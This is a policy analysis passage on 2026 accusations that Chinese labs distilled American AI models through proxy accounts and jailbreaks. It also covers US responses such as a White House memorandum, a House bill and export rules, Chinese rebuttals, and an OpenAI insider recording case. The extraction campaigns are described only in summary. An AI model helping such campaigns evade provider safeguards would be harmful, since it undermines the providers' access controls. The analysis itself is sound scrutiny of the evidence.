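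It is hard to tell how much of this is new evidence. Five of the six companies also appear in the report Anthropic published the same week, and Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities. The agencies may be repeating some of what companies such as Anthropic told them, and they may also have their own intelligence that they can't publish. The claim about StepFun must have come from another source, because StepFun is not among the seven labs Anthropic named.

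#### Whether distillation is the "core"

The agencies cite the size and sophistication of the campaigns as their reason for calling distillation the core, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A count of requests shows how much a lab asked for, but how much distillation contributed also depends on everything else the lab did, including its own training runs, research and data. The agencies say MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its own software. This may well have helped MiniMax and broken Anthropic's terms, but it is not distillation.

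#### Source models that came out too late

The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled 12 American models to train R1 and V3. But most of those models did not exist when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025.

| Model on the agencies' list | Released | Out before R1? | Out by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
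| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", probably refer to small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. No OpenAI model has either exact name.

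The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek released an updated R1 at the end of May 2025 and further versions of V3 through the rest of the year. The updated R1 could have learned from Claude 3.7 or the Gemini previews, and FDD reports that some developers accused DeepSeek of copying Gemini soon after that update. But it could not have learned from GPT-5, which came out more than two months later. A late version of V3 could have used all 12 models, but only if the distillation went on well past mid-2025. So the list and the dates cannot both be right, whichever versions the agencies meant. Most likely, someone took a list of models DeepSeek had used over a longer period and attached it to the company's two best-known products. That would be a drafting mistake, and DeepSeek may still have distilled every model on the list.

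The mistake matters most for R1, because it started the public argument about distillation. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure does cover only one training run, but it comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, when nearly all the models on the agencies' list were unreleased. If American models contributed to the original V3 and R1, they were GPT-4, GPT-4o or others that the agencies do not list, such as o1.

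The agencies also make smaller slips. They say that in late 2025 MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Again, the agencies may mean a later version of M2. Their list for Moonshot includes "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", two names for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and build on, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to use it.

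The agencies' more important claim is that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published its safety documentation for Fable 5 in June, and K3 came out on 16 July, so Moonshot could have done this only in the last weeks of training. Anthropic's account does not confirm the claim. It describes Moonshot's campaign at some length without mentioning Fable, and says that the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot relayed over ten days went to Claude Opus. The only lab it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up when Fable's safeguards got in the way. Moonshot might still have reached Fable by a route that Anthropic couldn't see or chose not to describe.

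#### What the Chinese government knew

The agencies give no reason for their claim that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. A Reuters review published in November and carried by NDTV gives the claim some support. It covered more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that the government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry. A policy package that eight Chinese agencies published in January supports distillation for manufacturing, and Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged techniques that need less computing power. The government documents include no instruction for companies to distil American models.

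Reuters also reported that American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. Chinese officials therefore quite likely knew about the practice by the summer of 2026. This is weak evidence about what they knew in 2024, and it does not show that they ordered or paid for anything.

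### How much the copying explains

Most of the evidence so far comes from the companies and agencies making the accusations, but the Reuters review drew on what Chinese researchers and companies had written themselves. Besides the Shanghai Jiao Tong experiment with 5,000 of o1's answers, Reuters found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the results, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, then trained a smaller model to do the planning. Other records describe software that automates such work and specialist staff who prepare the data.

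Distillation from American models is an established practice in China, and some researchers write about it openly. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appeals to teams short of computing power because one expensive query can be reused many times. But the papers Reuters describes are about improving smaller or specialised models. They contain little information about how the large models that compete with Claude and GPT were trained, or about fraudulent accounts.

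People who accept that distillation happens disagree about how much it matters. An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and each side had an interest in the answer it gave.

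Anthropic's position is close to Washington's. It wrote in its February report that the apparently rapid advances of the labs it accused "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", and that people were wrong to take them as proof that export controls had failed. Anthropic competes with those labs and has long campaigned for the controls. Its counts of exchanges don't prove its claim about the labs' progress, but commentators soon treated the matter as settled. Just Security cited the February disclosures and wrote that it was "now clear" that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may be true of later models, but Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, so those exchanges can't show what made R1 efficient.

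Moonshot is the only accused lab to have given its own explanation. In July it told China's *National Business Daily* that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. A lab can make such changes and also train the model on another model's answers, so the explanation does not rule out distillation. The statement also came two months before the September accusations, so it does not answer them. On K3's release, Quartz (2026) reported that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, so Moonshot still had to train a model of that size itself, whatever it copied.

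#### What the volumes could add

Data on this scale could not have replaced pretraining, the stage in which a large model first learns from an enormous quantity of general text. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 14.8 trillion tokens for that stage. If each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges in the September report was a full piece of reasoning of about 6,100 tokens, the average length of the mathematical examples in R1's training data, they would total about 140 billion tokens, or 1 per cent of what V3 needed. Alibaba's 151 million would come to about 6 per cent. These rough estimates are probably too high, since much of the traffic was not full reasoning.

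Fine-tuning, which comes later, needs far less data. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples in its own distillation experiment with an Alibaba model. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are about a fifth of that number, while MiniMax's 13 million are about 16 times the 800,000 and Alibaba's 151 million are nearly 190 times. Quality matters more than quantity, and replies with only a summary of Claude's reasoning would be less useful than the full text, which is why the labs tried so hard to get the full reasoning. But by Anthropic's count, most of the labs collected enough to make a real difference at this stage.

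This best fits the view that distillation helped a lot in the final stages of training, especially with coding and agentic work, but that the lab had to build the base model itself. Those final stages strongly affect scores on the tests used to compare Chinese and American models, so distillation could have narrowed the apparent gap considerably. The counts can't establish whether it was the main reason the gap narrowed.

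A better test would be to train the same base model with and without the collected answers and compare the results. Anthropic says distillation brought "significant uplift" in coding, agentic work and reasoning in its own research, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It does not give the size of the uplift or the number of exchanges, or name the student models, so nobody can apply the result to Kimi or Qwen.

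There is also some evidence from late November, when people familiar with Z.AI and Moonshot told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had slowed both companies' development. According to one of them, Moonshot was finding it harder to get data from Anthropic and OpenAI and had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. If that is right, Moonshot was still relying on American models four months after it had credited K3's gains to its own architecture. The sources are again unnamed, and the safeguards were only part of the reason Z.AI slowed down. Still, if the labs had gained little from American models' answers, restricting access to them would not have slowed development or led Moonshot to look for other sources.

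## How Washington and Beijing responded to the distillation reports

OpenAI and Anthropic took their complaints about distillation by Chinese labs to Washington, and by the end of April 2026 the complaints had become a dispute between governments. The White House had accused entities in China of copying American models on an industrial scale, a House committee had approved a bill to punish them, and the State Department had reportedly sent Beijing a formal message. Penalties came more slowly, and the measure most likely to hold Chinese labs back that year was a November rule on overseas data centres, which dealt with chips rather than distillation.

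In early April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google started sharing information about suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded with Microsoft in 2023 to work on safety. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an essay from a centre at China's Fudan University, points out that this had not been among the forum's stated purposes. On 16 April the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Asia Times quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that Chinese labs lacked the chips to develop the models themselves, so "they prefer to simply steal them from their American competitors".

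### What the White House memorandum ordered

A week later, on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major US response to the companies' complaints. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and were using jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) to expose proprietary information.

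Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) summarises the four commitments that followed. The government would:

- tell American AI companies who was distilling their models and how;
- help the companies coordinate against it;
- work with them on best practices for detecting and countering it;
- explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

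Only the last is about punishment, and it does not commit the government to any specific action. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank memo, asked for specific accountability measures and a policy on the link between distillation and access to chips. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends the vagueness. It argues that officials can bargain with a sanction they may impose or withhold, but not with an automatic one. This bargaining works only if Beijing believes that officials might impose the sanction.

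Antitrust law was an obstacle to the second commitment because it limits what competitors may tell each other. Bloomberg had reported in April that the three companies were sharing little about distillation because they weren't sure what the law allowed. An article in Just Security argued that narrow exchanges about fraudulent accounts would probably be legal, but that company lawyers would still be cautious without a clear statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The writer's organisation had asked both agencies for guidance. The agencies had issued such a statement for cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress wrote a similar protection into law the next year.

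Kratsios also wrote that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but appear comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This is in tension with an American official's later statement to Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. If the copies only look as good, the real gap has narrowed less than the scores suggest. The two claims can be reconciled, since a somewhat weaker model at a much lower price can still take customers from OpenAI or Anthropic. But then the harm is mostly commercial, and calling it a threat to national security requires a further argument, which for Kratsios was that distillers can strip out a model's safeguards.

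### What the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would do

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April, with Moolenaar as co-sponsor. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April, the day before the memorandum.

Most of the argument about the bill concerns one definition. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the text as introduced, a "model extraction attack" means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to build or improve another model, where the person making the queries does any one of these things:

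1. gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
2. uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
3. violates terms of use that specifically prohibit training other models on the outputs.

Under the third item, a foreign company that trains on a model's answers has carried out an attack even if it signed up in its own name and paid its bills. Officials may infer the company's purpose from circumstances such as the volume of its queries or their timing relative to the development of another model. Eligibility for federal sanctions would then depend on a private contract that the provider can rewrite. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, relays this objection from unnamed experts, along with a proposal that the law require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. The sponsors would give up little by making this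 change, because the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI described in most detail involved disguised accounts or worse.

The bill applies only to foreign entities that carry out such attacks. If an American start-up trained on Claude's answers in breach of the same terms, only Anthropic would have grounds to act against it. The bill's opening section also lists model weights and architectures among the things that extraction attacks obtain. Distillation yields neither, so a reader could easily think Chinese labs had taken the model files.

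If the bill became law, the State Department would have 180 days to identify the foreign entities that had carried out attacks, the resellers that had supplied them with accounts, and any government bodies that had helped. It would publish the attackers' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The President could choose to freeze their property in the United States. The Commerce Department and other agencies would vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. As introduced, the bill requires this vote only for extraction after the first assessment, so the campaigns reported in early 2026 would not trigger it.

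The assessment may be the most useful part. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular lab's work, and that the debate has rested on disclosures by the companies that complained. A government report could improve on that, but the State Department could not publish a company's confidential information without its permission, so it might list an accused lab without publishing much of the evidence. The critics 何 cites want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation.

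Supporters present the bill as a complement to chip controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says it would close a loophole through which China gets round those controls "by distilling U.S. closed-source models instead of training its own". This overstates the case, since a lab that distils still has to train a base model. A better argument is that distillation lets a lab get more out of the chips it has.

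The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) put the bill's cost at $35 million up to 2031, with work for the equivalent of five full-time employees. The office expected the export controls and sanctions to affect very few additional people and entities. But Just Security notes that cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to listed labs, and that full sanctions would raise hard questions for American firms whose products are built on Chinese models. The American coding company Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on Moonshot's openly released Kimi K2.5.

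In late July, 何 still listed the committee's vote as the latest step for H.R. 8283. Just Security had suggested that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers circulated export-control language for the defence bill in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) named four proposals in the drafts, all about chips or the machines that make them. H.R. 8283 was not among them, though the list may not be complete. If H.R. 8283 does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

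Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported in October on a separate bill that focuses on defence. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, develop guidance for companies.

### DeepSeek stays off the Entity List

The US government could already blacklist a Chinese lab under existing law. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report of 17 June that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. The Trump administration had held off because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing.

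The committee therefore reached its decision before OpenAI and Anthropic published their detailed accusations in February 2026. American officials had also made a different public case against DeepSeek. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that the company supported China's military and intelligence operations. If the administration lists DeepSeek later, the listing alone will not show that the distillation reports led to it.

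The delay is consistent with the timing of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* noted in April that the memorandum could complicate the trip, where Trump hoped for economic concessions. The administration made the accusation before the visit but had still not imposed the best-known available penalty a month after it.

The State Department told American diplomats on 24 April to warn their foreign counterparts about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to press reports cited by Just Security. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House accused the company of building K3 by covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). American security agencies repeated the charge in September, but Anthropic's account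 that month did not confirm it.

American officials also raised distillation directly with Chinese regulators at the July talks in Chengdu. Chinese developers had reportedly asked their own industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends, and H.R. 8283 is meant to draw a similar line. The two governments therefore had at least something practical to discuss.

The administration penalised Chinese companies over AI secrets in October, but those sanctions concerned Linwei Ding's files, not distillation. In November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

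### Two Chinese defences

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the American claims groundless and accused Washington of smearing the achievements of China's AI industry, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. He urged the United States to "stop suppressing China's technological development". The Chinese embassy in Washington said China attached great importance to intellectual property. It credited the country's progress to its own effort and to international cooperation, in a statement quoted in *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* (Eadicicco, 2026).

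The Fudan essay of 20 May makes a fuller and different defence, though it represents a university centre, not the government. Guo said the claims had no basis, while the essay argues that training on a stronger model's outputs is a recognised technique and that Americans call it theft only when Chinese companies do it. It cites Alpaca and Vicuna, two early models that Stanford and Berkeley researchers trained on material from OpenAI's GPT models.

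The examples from Stanford and Berkeley are a good answer to anyone who objects to all distillation, but they do not address Kratsios's accusations about proxy accounts and jailbreaks. His memorandum accepted that legitimate distillation is an essential part of the field.

Fudan's main example of American companies distilling Chinese models is Cursor's Composer 2. Cursor was slow to admit that it had started from Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot had released that model for others to build on, so Cursor did not need false identities to get it. The essay is more persuasive on copyright, where the charge of hypocrisy that OpenAI faced in 2025 also fits Anthropic. Authors sued Anthropic for allegedly downloading about 7 million pirated books, and the company agreed to a proposed settlement of $1.5 billion.

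The essay then argues that security is a pretext, and that American companies want their government to protect the billions they have spent on training from cheaper competitors. The companies clearly have that interest, and Anthropic used its February report to argue for chip controls. But Washington made little use of the distillation charge in the months after the memorandum, even though it had a list of more than 100 companies ready, which is surprising if it wanted the charge as a pretext for containing China.

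Fudan also denies that copying explains China's progress, pointing to DeepSeek's published advances in model design, which nobody could extract from a chatbot's answers. Yet it expects American countermeasures to raise costs in the late stages of training and to leave a gap in the supply of high-quality synthetic data (training material that models generate). Such a gap would open only if Chinese developers had been getting much of this data from American models. The essay predicts that the restrictions will push them to innovate on their own in the longer run.

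### "Distillation", "attack" and "theft"

The documents describe much the same conduct in very different words.

| Source, 2026 | Words | What the words suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | "distillation attacks" | A hostile act against a computer system |
| U.S. House of Representatives, bill of April | "model extraction attack", with "Theft" in the title | A crime, though breach of contract is enough |
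| Kratsios's memorandum, April | "adversarial distillation", "exploiting" | A technique put to a hostile use |
| State Department cable, April | "steal intellectual property" | Property that someone owned and lost |
| House China committee report, April | "industrial espionage" | Spying for commercial secrets |
| Fudan University, May | "widely accepted industry technique" | Ordinary engineering |

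"Distillation" is the name of a training method and doesn't indicate whether anyone gave permission. Machine-learning security researchers use "attack" for any procedure that copies a model through its answers, but most people outside the field will picture a break-in. Calling distillation "theft" assumes that the company still owned the answers, or the abilities behind them, after selling access, which no court has settled. "Fraud" would fit the reported use of false identities better than most of these words, but it suggests a dispute over how the labs got their accounts rather than a race.

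The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that the House China committee wanted the Commerce Department to "treat model extraction as industrial espionage" and recommended sending cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. Whatever the committee called the conduct, prosecutors would still have had to identify a trade secret and prove intent.

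Some news reports went further than the memorandum. Kratsios blamed entities based in China, a phrase that covers private companies. Semafor's *US accuses China of AI theft* said the administration had accused China itself, and Axios wrote of "China-backed actors". The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) called distillation espionage in its headline and described foreign entities "cracking into" American networks, whereas Kratsios had described people misusing accounts. Axios also mentioned the Ding case alongside the memorandum and said that Ding had been indicted for sharing secrets with two Chinese companies, although the trial coverage describes no handover of the files. Readers could reasonably have concluded that Chinese spies had broken into American labs.

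### The November rule on overseas computing

American export controls had long kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule restricting such rentals, effective three days later. Operators outside the United States now need a licence to provide companies headquartered in China with computing power above a threshold that The Business Times puts at roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Some operators already providing this service have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies.

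DeepSeek's published figures help show what a lab could do under the threshold. R1's reinforcement learning and fine-tuning took 147,000 chip-hours, which 750 similar chips could supply in about eight days. Training the base model, V3, took 2.8 million chip-hours ($5.6 million at $2 an hour), which would take the same 750 chips about five months. A model as large as Kimi K3 would presumably take much longer. A lab under the threshold could therefore refine a model like V3 but would struggle to train a new flagship.

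Reuters, VOA and Lau and colleagues all describe the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not import. None of them gives distillation as a reason for it. Supporters of tighter controls had linked distillation to chip shortages for months. Moolenaar, for example, said that labs short of chips preferred to steal. The distillation charge may therefore have made officials more willing to act, but a scandal at Nvidia was a more immediate pressure. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. The rule came out eighteen days later, though officials may well have been drafting it already.

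#### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

In a late-November report carried by The Business Times, Reuters attributed delays at two Chinese labs to both the blocking of distillation and limits on chips. The dates help distinguish the two causes.

Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. A person familiar with the matter said the release was delayed partly because of safeguards against distillation. The new rule can explain little of that delay, since it took effect only on 19 November and gave existing operators 90 days. Z.AI had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, the company released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches much larger ones.

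Moonshot released major versions of Kimi in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so the next was due around January 2027 and was not yet late. A person with knowledge of its operations said the usual six months between releases could stretch to a year or more, with Kimi K4 arriving around the middle of 2027, but only if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing. That forecast concerns access to chips, and Reuters gives no comparable estimate of how much the safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot.

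Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two restrictions affect different stages of training. Blocking distillation hurts post-training, the refinement of an existing model, so its earliest effect is to delay intermediate releases. Limits on remote computing hurt the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. The division isn't exact, because flagships also need post-training before release, and distillation safeguards reportedly delayed one of them, GLM-5.5.

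The effects will also differ between companies. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its chips. Chan expects the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term, but the shift to domestic chips could make the Chinese industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

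The two restrictions may also work against each other. Distillation saves computing power, so leaving Chinese labs with fewer chips gives them more reason to seek American models' answers.

### What the reports changed

The 2026 reports do well on the first of the four checks, whether people cited the incidents by name. Moolenaar said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had verified the practice, and the State Department's cable named the three labs that Anthropic had accused in February.

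The evidence of an effect on policy is also better than in any of the earlier cases. Asia Times writes that criticism in Washington of Chinese distillation had cooled for almost a year before the new reports revived it. The memorandum, the bill and the cable all followed within about ten weeks, and all deal with distillation itself. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already mentioned "adversarial data distillation", according to Fudan, but these documents turned that mention into an accusation that diplomats carried to other governments. The reports had much less visible effect on penalties. According to Reuters, the American companies' own safeguards were part of what had slowed Z.AI by November.

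Many of those involved had taken the same positions before. In April 2025 the House China committee had accused DeepSeek of stealing from American models, and Anthropic had long campaigned for chip controls. The White House's role was newer. One of Trump's advisers had made the accusation in a television interview in 2025, but in 2026 it came in a memorandum to every department.

The evidence of disguised accounts supports most of what NSTM-4 ordered, such as sharing intelligence and improving detection. It would also support action against the resellers that supply the accounts, which H.R. 8283 provides for. It does not support the word "espionage", and it only partly supports Moolenaar's claim that Chinese labs steal models because they can't develop their own. Z.AI and Moonshot were still training their own models in November, which is why they were worried about losing computing power.

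## Insider and corporate cases without a proven link to China

OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in one of the company's conference rooms on 30 September 2026, the same day OpenAI published its accusations against Moonshot. The engineer accused of planting it is Saudi, and prosecutors have charged him with illegal recording, not with either of the two trade-secret crimes. Allegations that employees took files from one company to another led to litigation between Apple and OpenAI, and to a lawsuit by xAI against an engineer who had joined OpenAI. None of these cases has a proven link to China. Comparing them with Ding's case helps show how much the suspected beneficiary affects what people call a theft.

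### The recorder behind the television

Someone had wrapped the device in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port at the back of a television in a room reserved for executives. The Justice Department says this happened around 28 September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room. According to a Hebrew-language report on the criminal complaint, the camera filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer, coming in and looking behind the television on 5 October. That day security staff also searched a bag he had left in another room and found a similar recorder, his wallet and his identity card. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

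Alfozan has been a permanent resident of the United States since 2020 and had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the complaint, he spent about a month, from mid-August, asking an AI tool at work about the company's meeting rooms. He asked where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and which meetings a particular room had that day. Investigators say someone also used a chatbot account linked to his partner to ask how to build a recorder and access it remotely. The complaint does not say why he wanted the recordings or who was meant to receive them.

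Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. The charge carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Prosecutors do not have to show that the conversations contained a trade secret or that a foreign government stood to gain. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His first lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that the government had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

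OpenAI said it had no indication that anyone had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to a BBC report cited in Origo's *Lehallgatóeszközt találtak az OpenAI vezetői irodájában, egy mérnök rejtette el* (2026). That statement doesn't cover conversations the microphone may have recorded. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* describes a room where people discussed technical research, product plans, business strategy and partnerships. If the device worked, it could have captured algorithmic secrets and commercial plans, much the same material that was at risk in the 2023 forum breach.

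### The recordings and the Saudi contacts

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail on 19 October. EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026) reports that the defence had offered Alfozan's assets and the backing of the Saudi consulate. Prosecutors replied that he had travel plans and that his family had left after his arrest. When he applied again in November, they opposed the request and gave much more detail about what he had allegedly done.

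Prosecutors said the engineer's personal laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the *Financial Times*. He allegedly recorded dozens of meetings in three weeks of September. If the device that staff found was installed on 28 September, it cannot have made all these recordings, because it was in place for only two days. If the prosecutors are right, the recording began well before then.

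Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) adds that he allegedly made AI transcripts, sorted them by date, renamed them by content and uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox. His phone also held pictures of a confidential partnership document. This looks more organised than idle curiosity, though it doesn't show who the material was for.

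Prosecutors also described his "frequent communication" with people affiliated with the Saudi government. He allegedly asked Codex, OpenAI's productivity tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. He allegedly looked for information on a visit by ministry officials to OpenAI on 9 September, and later for internal messages about it. He had also been in touch with the minister, Abdullah Alswaha.

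Some contact with officials would be expected of someone in Alfozan's position. He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and a regular presence where Silicon Valley and the kingdom did business, and Alswaha attended a round table that he hosted in September. His position does less to explain the searches for internal messages about the ministry's visit, but they are not evidence that he gave anyone the answers. His lawyers say the government has produced no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence, and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer.

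Shortly before the bail hearing, prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of no evidence of spying or trade-secret theft by Alfozan, and none that he had worked for another country's government. Yet at the hearing on 24 November, the prosecutor Nick Parker said that investigators had "certainly" found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The two statements can both be true, because having a secret on a computer does not prove the intent that the crime requires. Parker also said that one device held 540 recordings, only dozens of which captured OpenAI meetings.

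Tse granted bail, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The conditions were a $1 million bond, an ankle monitor, a curfew and an order to stay in northern California. Judge Chhabria, who had overturned Ding's espionage convictions three months earlier, had also questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

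Tse's "right now" matters because the investigation is still going on. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) quotes prosecutors objecting that the defence "appears to presume, without support" that the investigation has finished. In Ding's case, prosecutors added the espionage counts eleven months after the first indictment.

Prosecutors had stronger evidence in an older Saudi case, where they could point to both a recipient and a payment. Neither has been reported so far about Alfozan. In 2019 prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees and a third man with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* describes the alleged offence as giving Saudi representatives private information about Twitter users. One of the employees, Ahmad Abouammo, allegedly received hundreds of thousands of dollars.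 The department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* lists a guilty verdict on the foreign-agent count, although jurors acquitted him on five counts of wire fraud.

### National security without a stated motive

Officials called the Alfozan case a matter of national security from the start. The Justice Department gave no motive but called the arrest important for national security, according to Infostart's *Nemzetbiztonsági ügy az OpenAI-nál* (2026), which relays *The Washington Post*. FBI director Kash Patel said protecting the secrets behind AI was "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also said the case had national-security implications.

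These statements are compatible with the modest charge, because a hidden microphone in a room where OpenAI discusses its dealings with governments is a security problem whoever put it there. But counterintelligence means protection against foreign spies, so Patel's use of the word suggested foreign involvement, which the complaint had left open. Goswami (2026), in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, took the FBI's speed and public announcement as signs of how much the government and the labs had at stake.

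Some commentators went further than the officials. Leavy (2026) published *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* the day after the announcement, while conceding in the article that nobody knew the motive. Leavy compared AI to the atomic bomb and argued that one conversation from a lab's boardroom could save a competitor years of research and billions of dollars. That may be true if someone explained an important method in enough detail to use, but most executive meetings probably don't include such explanations, and the value of these recordings is unknown.

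Randy Watt, whose firm assesses threats for companies, told *The Wall Street Journal*, in an article carried by Mint, that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". There may well be others, but one arrest isn't enough to estimate how many, and Watt's firm benefits when companies believe him.

### xAI, Apple and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued an engineer who had left for OpenAI, claiming that he had taken confidential files with him. Apple and OpenAI have been in litigation over similar claims about poached employees and confidential files. These are allegations in civil suits, where one company asks a court for damages or an order against someone else, and the government is not a party.

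The claims resemble the surviving part of the Ding case, his conviction for trade-secret theft. The theft statute also applies when an American competitor benefits. Prosecutors could in principle charge the former employees with the same crime if they did what the suits allege and the files held real trade secrets.

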